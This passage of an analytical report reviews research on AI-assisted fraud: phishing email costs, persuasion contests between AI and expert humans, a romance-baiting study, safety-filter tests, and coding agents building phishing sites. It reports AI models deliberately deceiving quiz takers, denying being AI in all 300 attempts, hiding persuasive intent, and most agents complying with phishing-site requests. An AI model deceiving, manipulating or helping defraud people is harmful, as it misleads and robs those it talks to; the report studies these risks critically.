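These sums leave out the cost of building the system. Heiding and colleagues estimated that theirs took 260 hours, or $5,200 at $20 an hour. An attacker would recover that after about 5,500 emails, counting only the saving per click compared with making the emails by hand. At the $62 an hour they assume for a machine learning engineer, it would take about 17,000 emails. A criminal who buys or copies a finished system avoids most of this cost. The same researchers estimate that replacing sending domains blocked by filters adds about a cent per email.

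A much larger omission is the cost of the work that follows a click, which is the same whether a person or a model wrote the first email. Saving $2.30 on that email may change little for a criminal group whose staff already spend most of their time on the later work.

### The unexplained filter result

The cost calculations also assume that the emails reach the inbox. Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged only one of 3,949 emails. However, the sending server was on the filter's allow-list of senders whose mail it lets through, so that it would not flag the emails during delivery. The result therefore does not show that filters offer almost no protection.

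The researchers may have tested the filter separately, but they describe no such test. The number 3,949 also matches none of their totals for emails written, sent or delivered. Without an explanation, the result is not evidence that the emails would have got past a filter in normal use.

The 101-person trial provides a little more evidence, because its emails had to pass the ordinary filters of each recipient's email provider. The filters blocked none of the AI-written emails, though they had stopped some of the older phishing emails that the researchers tried out for the control group. But the trial sent only about 50 AI-written emails, in small batches. Thousands of emails from a handful of unfamiliar senders are much easier to notice, however well written they are. Czybik and colleagues point out that once somebody had spotted the campaign, a filter could have reliably blocked it by the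 names of its invented senders.

To remove the cost advantage of automated emails, a filter would have to stop about 97% of them while letting every hand-written one through. Stopping half would only double the cost per click of automated emails to $0.60, compared with $10 for hand-written ones.

### Why people won here and only tied in the smaller trial

At Braunschweig, the human researcher beat the AI by 24.2% to 10.4%, a lead of 14 percentage points (95% interval about 5 to 22). In the 101-person trial, human experts and AI both scored 54%, but the trial was too small to rule out a human lead of up to 28 points. Its tie is therefore compatible with the Braunschweig result, though it does not suggest a human lead.

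The studies also compared different things.

| | Braunschweig | 101-person trial |
|---|---|---|
| AI that wrote the emails | Small open-weight model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Human emails | One per recipient, seven minutes each | One for the whole group |
| Emails compared | 3,177 by AI, 99 by hand | 26 by AI, 24 by hand |
| Recipients | University employees | Volunteers recruited on and around campuses |
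| What they expected | A phishing exercise in the coming weeks | Targeted marketing emails |

The last two rows help explain why so many more people clicked in the trial. Braunschweig's employees had regular phishing training, and a week before the emails began they were told about the exercise and instructed to delete anything suspicious. The trial's volunteers had signed up to be emailed. But these conditions applied to human and AI emails alike, so they do not readily explain why the human emails did better in one study and equally well in the other.

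The human emails probably explain more. In the trial, only the AI had researched each recipient. At Braunschweig, both sides personalised their emails, and the human did it better with the same information. A possible explanation for both results is that a skilled person still used personal facts better than the AI, but the AI could make up the difference when only it had them. However, the human result at Braunschweig comes from one researcher, and another specialist might have done much worse or better.

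The models differed too. Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people and found it produced better profiles than their small models, but they did not measure clicks. They regard their 10% as a lower bound for stronger models and the human's 24.2% as an upper bound. There is no good reason for the upper bound, since an email could do better than one produced by seven minutes of one researcher's work, and Hoxhunt's AI agent had already slightly outperformed its human specialists in 2025.

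In more recent research at Brigham Young University, AI-written messages also outperformed human-written ones, fooling people about 28% of the time compared with 21%. KSL's September 2026 news report on the research, *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, does not give the number of participants or explain what counted as being fooled, so the result adds little weight on its own.

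Reading the result as a lower bound is more reasonable, but it also has problems. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by the Berlin institute where Czybik works, argues that the true effect is probably larger because the models were simple and the staff were trained and forewarned. Stronger models would probably do better, but the warning is likely to have reduced clicks on the generic emails too, so it may not have hidden any of personalisation's advantage. The allow-list also helped every email in the study, and a real attacker could not count on that help.

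The evidence so far indicates only that, in 2025, small models that anyone could run made phishing emails more effective for a few cents each, but fell well short of a specialist who spent seven minutes on each target. Neither study tested the strongest current models, so it is unknown whether they would also fall short.

### What a decisive study would need

In a better experiment, several human specialists, a small open-weight model and one of the strongest current models would write emails using the same facts about each recipient and the same choice of subjects. Researchers would randomly assign recipients to these writers within groups that have similar amounts of public information. Another group would receive impersonal emails on the same subjects, to separate the effect of personal details from that of a well-chosen topic. Independent readers would check the facts in every email to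 help establish whether errors explain the poor results with well-documented people.

Phishing tests should measure leaked credentials and reports to the security team as well as clicks. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) covers an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that makes this case. Personalisation may make such reports rarer. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, as the amount of personal detail in an email increased, participants who would not click became less likely to say they would report it and more likely to say they would delete it.

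The emails would also need to pass through a normal filter, with a record of how many it stopped. Dropping the advance warning is harder because Braunschweig's administration and staff council required it. The staff council also insisted on anonymous results so that no employee could suffer for clicking.

The largest practical obstacle is writing the human emails for comparison. About 110 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one at Braunschweig, but distinguishing a click rate of 10% from one of 12% would take about 3,800 per group. Writing 3,800 emails by hand would take about 440 hours at seven minutes each. At the 34 minutes Heiding and colleagues needed to research and write to each person properly, it would take one specialist more than a year of full-time work.

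## Persuasive conversation: AI against expert human persuaders

A persuader in a conversation can answer doubts as they come up, which a single email cannot do. Until 2025, research gave little reason to think AI was better at this than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that directly compared models with human persuaders. The average difference was practically zero, with a Hedges' g of 0.02. Hedges' g is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. The 95% interval, from −0.05 to 0.09, rules out a large average advantage for either side.

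The results behind that average varied widely, and about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies, not chance. The search for studies ended in May 2025, five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed several of these differences together, AI's performance relative to humans was about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. But that analysis fitted five factors to only twelve results and also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, so it is weak evidence at most.

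### AI against debaters and canvassers

Earlier tests of persuasion in conversation had mostly compared AI with crowd workers, ordinary people who do small online jobs. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for experts who could persuade better than AI. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 typed conversations.

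In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, talked to a randomly assigned human or AI persuader without being told which, and rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information.

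The human persuaders were skilled and had financial incentives to do well. The researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 crowd workers and invited the best tenth, of whom 87 took part. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals everyone would argue for. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. In each of these groups, the four most persuasive people won between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, which averaged £8 to £10 and was larger the better they did relative to AI.

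| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in attitudes | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
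| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

(The shifts are relative to the control group.)

None of these leads is likely to be due to chance. The AI led the debaters by 4.6 pp (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1) and the canvassers by 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5). The row for coached debaters compares them with the AI in their own experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average over all three. Against the AI in their own experiment, the uncoached debaters trailed by 6.0 pp, so the gap narrowed by about 2 pp after coaching. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each earlier conversation had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written instead, but their own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

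Among the crowd workers and debaters, no individual's estimated effect matched AI's. The highest was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 pp for AI. But these persuaders averaged only 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on the group. The statistical method pulls such noisy estimates towards the group's average, which could hide one outstanding person. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, but about 16 would have been by chance if everyone had been exactly as good as AI.

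The format probably helped AI, because debaters and canvassers normally speak and here they had to type. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople or negotiators might do better, as might anyone the listener already knows and trusts. Their result applies to strangers typing to each other, which is how many frauds begin.

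### The donation experiment

The fourth experiment involved money, because changing an opinion costs nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from the same firm each tried to raise donations for Save the Children, for which the firm had collected £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's lead over canvassers was therefore 14.7 pp of the bonus, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Most of this lead came from larger gifts rather than from more people giving. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 pp higher with AI, while donors gave 12.9 pp more of their bonus.

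By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither a chat with ChatGPT nor one with another person changed how much of a possible £97 lottery prize people would give to a malaria charity. The experiment had three groups of up to 150 people. The AI and human advisers were not told to push for a donation, and participants knew which they were talking to. The lack of a persuasive goal could explain why this result differs from the previous one, but so could the sum, which was almost a hundred times larger.

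In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated the policy proposals 5 to 10 months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

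Such fading would matter a lot to a political campaign that talks to voters in spring and needs their support in autumn. It matters less to a fraudster, who needs the victim's belief to last only until the payment and can talk to the victim every day until then.

### Why AI was more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead to the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims, far more than a human one.

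To test this explanation, the researchers limited one group of AI persuaders to the debaters' pace and average message length. The AI's checkable claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and its effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 pp. The slowed AI and the coached debaters were then equally persuasive (difference 0.0 pp, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants' ratings also fit the explanation: scores for argument strength and how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points out of 100, about twice as much as scores for enjoyment and feeling understood.

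Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. It also predicted success better than word count did. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI's advantage over humans disappeared.

The slowed AI fits this account less well than its tie with the coached debaters suggests. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three to about four and a half. The slowed AI made 12, more than two and a half times as many, but was no more persuasive. Cutting AI's claims from 37 to 12 had reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 pp. If a given proportional difference in claims had the same effect between humans and AI, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 pp. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something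 else about long, instant replies gives AI part of its advantage. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects.

It does show that AI's lead over experts depends on it writing in a way no human could. These conversations count against an earlier explanation, that models sound more certain than people, because the AI used fewer words such as "completely" and "totally" than the humans did.

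### Whether people notice false claims

A persuader who wins by making many claims can succeed even if some are false. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check persuaders' claims against web searches. Participants whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more inclined to think the partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and the two kinds were about equally associated with a change of mind.

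These persuaders argued for real policies, so most had little need to lie. Liu, Salvi and colleagues tested deliberate deception in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). (An earlier version of their study is one of the seven in the meta-analysis.) Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for persuading them, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

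When the partner argued for the wrong answer, participants chose it 45.7% of the time if the partner was Claude and 35.4% if it was a human. Many would have been wrong anyway, since people who took the quiz alone got only 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude's deception lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, about twice the 7.8-point drop caused by human deception.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question, almost entirely on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After participants had seen through one of its false arguments, they followed 60.5% of its later suggestions, down from 72.6%. Seeing through a human's false argument made no such difference. In a fraud that needs a long series of lies, one exposed lie could therefore do more harm to an AI's chances than to a human's. However,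 participants knew that their partner's suggestions might be unhelpful, and each question tested the partner's honesty again, whereas victims of a romance scam may have weeks of pleasant conversation before they hear a claim they have any reason to check.

### The romance-baiting experiment

The experiment closest to an actual scam is the week-long one by Gressel and colleagues, mentioned earlier. In it, 46% of volunteers installed a harmless app when their AI partner asked them to, compared with 18% when their human partner did. The 32 people who enrolled came from a university community and its contacts, and thought the study was about how people form relationships online. They chatted with each partner over WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed a plan for building trust that the researchers had based on scammers' manuals, though the conversations stayed platonic.

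Ten volunteers dropped out. The 22 who finished trusted the AI more on a combined score from three questionnaires (p = 0.007).

About ten people complied with the AI and four with the human, but this difference may not be statistically significant. Every volunteer received both requests, so significance depends on how many installed both apps. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, a standard test gives p = 0.03. If only three did, it gives p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, each with its own pretext, so some volunteers may have preferred one app.

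The human partners were also not scammers but university staff, who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues point out that they lacked the months of practice that workers in scam compounds have. They may also have had less time for the task than the AI and shown less enthusiasm. Volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. Several praised it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive".

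The AI cannot have succeeded here by supplying large numbers of facts, because it wrote short, informal messages and waited before answering so that it would pass as human. Its attention and constant availability are more likely reasons, and neither depends on writing faster than a person can. If so, AI has a second advantage, which it keeps even when it pretends to be human. The evidence for this second advantage comes from 22 people, compared with thousands for its advantage in supplying facts.

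### The test of safety filters

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether existing safeguards would interfere with such a scam. They asked three models instructed to pose as a person questions such as "Are you an AI?" In 300 attempts, none admitted to being an AI. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones do not necessarily refuse to help with fraud. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), eight of ten commercially hosted models agreed to play a fraudulent seller in almost every conversation, and only Grok always refused.

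The researchers then tested three filters that developers use to screen messages for harmful content: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They used 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues written by GPT-4.1, because sending victims' real conversations to outside companies would have been unethical. Experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues.

| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
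|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Each percentage is the share of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message. Gressel and colleagues still put the detection rate for romance-baiting at 0%, because every flag was for something else and was mistaken. For example, OpenAI's filter classified a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

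This test was hard to pass because OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language, which a romance scammer has good reason to avoid. The dialogues also stopped before anyone asked for money, so a filter that checks one message at a time would have found nothing fraudulent. A filter that flagged such chats might also flag many real friendships. Gressel and colleagues recommend building a system that tracks the whole conversation and detects when affection turns into investment advice, which would have a better chance of catching the scam. But by then a human specialist may have taken over from the AI, perhaps on another app where the model's developer can't see the conversation.

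### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of manipulation, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. A third read cards that favoured one option. The rest chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. For half of these chats, the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

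Afterwards, participants believed they could commit real money by donating part of a bonus to a group that shared their view of the policy, staking it on their chosen investment strategy, or exchanging it for a trial of the supplement. The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially preferred the other option.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
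|---|---|---|---|
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Supplements: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplements: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

AI had its largest effect on investments, the subject closest to fraud. This may be partly because a chat explains a financial product better than a card does. For supplements, the cards were unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from other users, and participants found the AI repetitive. The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether a skilled person would have done better than Gemini.

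The AI changed what people did with their money much less than it changed their opinions. It raised the share of people who changed their preferred fund by 27 to 30 percentage points, but the share who staked money by only 8 to 10 points. The differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. Even the investment result is only loosely comparable to a victim paying a fraudster, because the AI promoted one of two funds and people could stake their bonus on either.

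In the policy chats, instructions to manipulate raised the share of Gemini's replies containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but about as many people changed their minds as without the instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while blaming other groups and casting doubt on outside information were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model that identified the techniques agreed with human judges only 57% of the time on difficult cases. Still, the results suggest that a persuader can succeed without obvious pressure, so people who look only for threats and urgency will miss some of the danger.

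### How far the results carry over to fraud

AI's lead over expert persuaders came from long, instant replies, which nobody could mistake for a stranger typing on a phone. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but it lost its lead over the coached debaters. A fraudster has to hide who is speaking, so an AI used in a romance scam would have to give up the same advantage.

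However, most scam workers are not world-champion debaters. The slowed AI moved attitudes about as much as the coached debaters, who moved them by 9.7 percentage points, while ordinary crowd workers moved them by 4.7. Scam workers have scripts and experience that crowd workers lack, so the gap between AI and scam workers may be smaller, but even a slowed AI could do better than many of the people it would replace. A fraudster who impersonates a company may not need to slow the AI down, since customers are used to quick, detailed answers from chatbots.

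Hiding the motive makes persuasion weaker but harder to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose a free e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot that promoted them. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the share fell to 40.7%, still almost twice the rate for search, and only 14.6% of people noticed any bias. A fraudster could accept being less persuasive in return for so little suspicion.

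People can also refuse to have the conversation, which most experiments rule out by paying them to take part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For some, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, which the researchers arranged for another group, moved views by 0.36, about ten times as much. Four in ten people in the first group never encountered the hidden arguments, and the views of those who did moved by only about 0.07.

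A scammer can raise the subject more directly than that chatbot could, but cannot make anyone reply. In the romance-baiting experiment, 10 of the 32 volunteers dropped out even though they were required to chat for 15 minutes a day, some because they lost interest. If the dropouts count as refusals, compliance with the AI falls from 46% to 31%. AI's advantage in conversation therefore applies only to people who reply and keep talking, a small and probably unusually trusting share of those scammers contact.

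Victims can also check what they hear. Liu and colleagues banned web searches during their quiz, and Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window. Someone who doubts an investment platform can look it up, ask a friend or consult another AI. Scammers try to prevent this by isolating their victims, but no experiment has tested how well AI can isolate people.

The experiments differ from real fraud most in the sums at stake. Participants risked a bonus of about a pound or a dollar, while romance-baiting victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot changed which free book people chose, but those it persuaded were no more willing than anyone else to give up even $1 to keep their book. Between 61% and 70% of people took the money instead. The donation experiment is the best evidence that AI can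 get more money out of people than professionals can, but it involved a well-known charity and a maximum loss of £1.

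## Fake storefronts and phishing sites built with AI

A scammer with a fake storefront doesn't have to talk to victims, because visitors already want to buy something and only have to believe in the shop until the payment goes through. AI can now build such a site in minutes, but criminals were already using templates to run tens of thousands of fake shops before that. How much AI helps them depends on which part of the site it replaces.

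### What AI changes, part by part

Domain names were cheap before AI, and criminals buy them in bulk. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) reports that criminals registered 77% of the domains used for phishing themselves, and that 37% of phishing domains came from services that sell many names at once. A model can suggest plausible names, but it doesn't make them cheaper to register, and some scammers don't use plausible names. Silent Push's *GhostVendors Exposed*, an investigation of more than 4,000 domains imitating well-known brands, includes a Facebook ad from May 2025 for a shop posing as Milwaukee Tools. The ad spelt the brand "Millaeke", and the shop's web address was a meaningless string of letters.

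Criminals can get convincing designs cheaply by renting phishing kits, which include ready-made copies of companies' pages, for a monthly fee. The Hacker News (2025) linked two of these kits to more than 17,500 domains imitating 316 brands. Fake storefronts can use the same software as real ones. Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* traced the network to a legitimate American service for launching online shops. The six designs Malwarebytes saw were two basic templates with cosmetic changes.

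AI helps fraudsters more when no template exists. Netcraft, a company that finds and removes fraudulent sites, says in *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* that fraudsters increasingly use AI site builders to copy the login pages of personnel software and benefits portals. Employees trust these pages, but few outsiders have heard of them, so a phishing kit full of famous brands doesn't help to copy them. AI replaces a programmer's work on a site that may have only a few hundred possible victims.

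AI can also reword product descriptions, which a template can't do. Listings copied word for word from a real shop are easy to detect. According to SiliconANGLE's *Netcraft highlights growing role of AI models in Black Friday fake store* (2024), fraudsters used models to rewrite Amazon listings, both to avoid checks for duplicates and to rank higher in search results.

AI has changed fake storefronts most by making it easier to support the seller's invented story. Scammers could always claim that a shop was closing after 50 years, but to show the owner at his workbench they had to hire a model or use someone else's photograph, which a suspicious shopper might trace. AI can now generate pictures and videos of any number of fictional owners, along with fake customer reviews.

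Scammers often find their victims through ads, which AI does not make cheaper. According to the FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, Americans reported losing more than $95 million in 2025 to scams that began when they ordered something after seeing an ad on social media. The agency warns that platforms don't always vet advertisers thoroughly. Search engines also sell ads to scammers. When McCarty Carino (2026), a reporter for the radio programme Marketplace, searched Google for the hair-care brand Davines, the top sponsored result was a fake shop. She noticed an extra letter in its address just before she pressed the button to buy.

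Unpaid traffic, by contrast, depends on content. In *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares*, the British consumer organisation Which? found seven accounts whose videos of supposedly handmade goods had drawn hundreds of thousands of views. If AI makes such videos cheaper to produce, each visitor costs the scammer less. Chatbots may become another source of visitors. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, Netcraft describes more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages aimed at cryptocurrency users and warns that pages like these could spread through AI search.

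AI changes the checkout less than any other part of a fake shop. A shop that steals card details needs a server to receive them, and one that takes payments needs a merchant account with a bank or payment company. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience of Purchase* describes the typical fake shop as relying on a fraudulently obtained merchant account. A model can write the payment page, but the scammer still has to deceive a bank or payment company to get the merchant account.

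### Coding agents asked to build phishing sites

The best test of how well AI can build such sites is *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Bissyande, 2026), from the University of Luxembourg. The researchers asked coding agents to copy a real website for use in spear phishing. They report testing 40 agents, but their results list only 37. Each agent made five attempts, and an attempt succeeded if the site ran without repairs.

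| Model family | Models | Working sites | Similarity to the original (relative scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5 | 23 of 25 | 18–25% |
| GPT | 5 | 18 of 25 | 27–100% |
| Grok | 5 | 18 of 25 | 0–25% |
| Claude | 5 | 17 of 25 | 17–23% |
| Qwen | 5 | 5 of 25 | 31% |
| Mistral | 4 | 1 of 20 | 31% |
| Llama | 5 | 0 of 25 | none to compare |
| Nova | 3 | 0 of 15 | none to compare |

(The counts follow from the paper's success rates for each model.)

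82 of 185 attempts produced a working site. The successful models took at most about 14 minutes, and where the researchers could record the cost, it was between 2 cents and $1.70.

Almost every model complied with the requests. The paper first reports that no model refused, but later reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 did, which would leave 35 of 37 that complied. The later statement fits the data better, since Claude Opus 4.5 produced no sites and used only about 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while every other Claude model used at least 370,000. The requests did not openly describe a crime, so models might refuse more often if the criminal purpose were stated.

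To score similarity, Malloy and Bissyande compared a screenshot of each copy with the original, pixel by pixel, then set the best result to 100% and the worst to 0%. GPT-5-Codex's score of 100% therefore means only that it made the closest copy, which may still have been poor. Pixel comparison also reduces the score of a convincing page whose contents sit slightly lower than in the original. No person judged whether any of the sites looked genuine.

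Capability explains only some of the differences between models. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o scored 27% for similarity, and the four newer ones scored between 54% and 100%. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro copied sites no more closely than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced fewer working sites than the smallest Gemini in the test. Only Claude Opus 4.5, the newest Claude model, refused.

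The researchers did not compare their results with any general measure of capability. Of the factors they measured, the best predictor of both success and similarity was the number of software tools a model used, for example to create files or run commands. This is partly circular, since a model that refuses, or only explains how to build a site, uses few tools and produces no site. The test environment also had built-in support for GPT, Claude and Gemini. Many of the other models' failed sites needed only small repairs, so a fraudster with a little programming knowledge could probably have got considerably more than 82 working sites from the same attempts.

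All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors are much better at programming, so attackers are unlikely to have trouble making a working copy of a page now. They had little trouble before, at least for brands that the rented kits already covered.

### How to tell that AI built a site

AI can build these sites, but that doesn't show how often criminals use it to do so. The clearest evidence of AI use is a site's address, because AI site builders often host what they generate on their own domain. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two phishing pages hosted this way in May 2025. Both pages only linked to other sites, which stole the passwords. A month later, the security company Proofpoint found copies of the delivery company UPS's site on an AI builder, promoted by nearly 3,500 emails, according to Security MEA's *Cybercriminals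 Exploit AI Website Creation App For Phishing*. Users of that builder can copy one another's projects, so some of its phishing sites may be duplicates that required little new AI generation.

Netcraft has tracked two such platforms. On one, abuse reports rose from fewer than 250 a month in January 2025 to more than 4,000 that October. On the other, attacks rose from about 10 a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. These figures don't show how much phishing there would have been without AI, because AI site builders also gained many legitimate users in those months, and some of the fraudsters had probably switched from rented kits. Netcraft argues that the builders are a better deal than kits, since they are often free and leave no trail of payments to a criminal supplier.

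Once a site has its own domain, investigators have to look for traces of AI in its text and code. Netcraft has found fraudulent pages that still contained the instructions given to the model, and some included the model's warnings about phishing. Such text is close to proof that AI was used, but only careless fraudsters leave it in.

Other signs are less certain. Netcraft's *Excessive Emojis as an AI Indicator* lists comments explaining obvious code, to-do lists of possible improvements, and emojis in programmers' notes. Some commercial phishing kits also use emojis, though mostly in the messages that send stolen data to the criminal. McCarty Carino reported that Netcraft used patterns in site code to identify 100,000 AI-generated sites imitating almost 200 brands. Nobody knows how many it missed, because an AI-built site with tidy code looks like any other. Honest developers also use AI,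 so signs of AI in a site's code don't show that it is a fraud.

A more recent figure has the same problem. The Atlanta Focal's *AI Is Making Fake Online Stores Harder to Spot This Holiday Season* (2026) reports that 74% of the suspected scam shops examined by the company Scamwise used AI-generated content. Without the same figure for honest shops, this could mean only that most new shops use AI.

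A trend can also depend on very few attackers. Netcraft's *Scam Sites at Scale* found that fraudulent sites with AI-written text nearly quadrupled between March and August 2024, but it linked the sharpest increase, in July, to a single criminal or group.

A polished appearance is not evidence that AI built a fake storefront. McCarty Carino calls the fake Davines shop a "likely" product of AI and notes that it had no spelling mistakes or clumsy graphics, but a direct copy of the real site would have had none either.

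### Invented family shops

Two news investigations in 2026 described shops with very similar stories, but only one had evidence of AI. *Visual investigation* (Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues, ABC News, 2026) identified dozens of retailers posing as struggling craftsmen or small family businesses. Denny Svehla, a musician from Illinois, bought caps from a man who had supposedly made them by hand since 1973 and was about to close his workshop, and he added a tip. The caps came from China and their quality was disappointing. At least three sites, each named after a different old man, made much the same pitch.

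Experts judged that the sellers' videos of craftspeople were AI-generated, and online detection tools gave the same result. Such tools make mistakes, and they are the only evidence ABC cites that an image of a wrecked shopfront was AI-generated. ABC's best evidence is four nearly identical videos in which different middle-aged men recite the same script in what seems to be the same garage. AI is a much simpler explanation for these videos than four hired actors.

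The Associated Press (2026) report describes two clothing shops, one featuring a 72-year-old knitter selling her last sweaters and the other featuring twin sisters who had inherited their mother's boutique. Both shops sold many of the same sweaters with identical stock photographs, and both had domains registered in China in November, just before the Christmas season. This is good evidence that the stories were false, but none of it is evidence of AI use. A disclaimer on the knitter's ad said the people in the photographs were models, and the report mentions AI only in a marketing professor's general remarks about such shops.

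The two kinds of shop can overlap. The Associated Press also interviewed Deanna Newman, who runs a real jewellery shop in Canada called C'est La Vie. Several sites had taken its name and claimed to have branches in cities including Birmingham and New York, and their angry customers complained to her. According to iAfrica's summary, a BBC investigation found AI-generated images on a C'est La Vie site supposedly run by a couple in Birmingham. This was probably one of the sites using Newman's shop name. If so, the fraud the Associated Press described involved AI, even though its own report contained no evidence of that. A lack of such evidence in a report is therefore weak grounds for ruling AI out.

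Many of these shops send buyers a product. Someone who pays a craftsman's price for a factory-made cap has lost less than someone who gets nothing, and may never find out that the cap was factory-made. Sending a product also makes the shop harder to remove, because its owner can argue that foreign-made goods aren't necessarily inferior, as a representative of one cap seller did to ABC.

### DoppelCart and BogusBazaar

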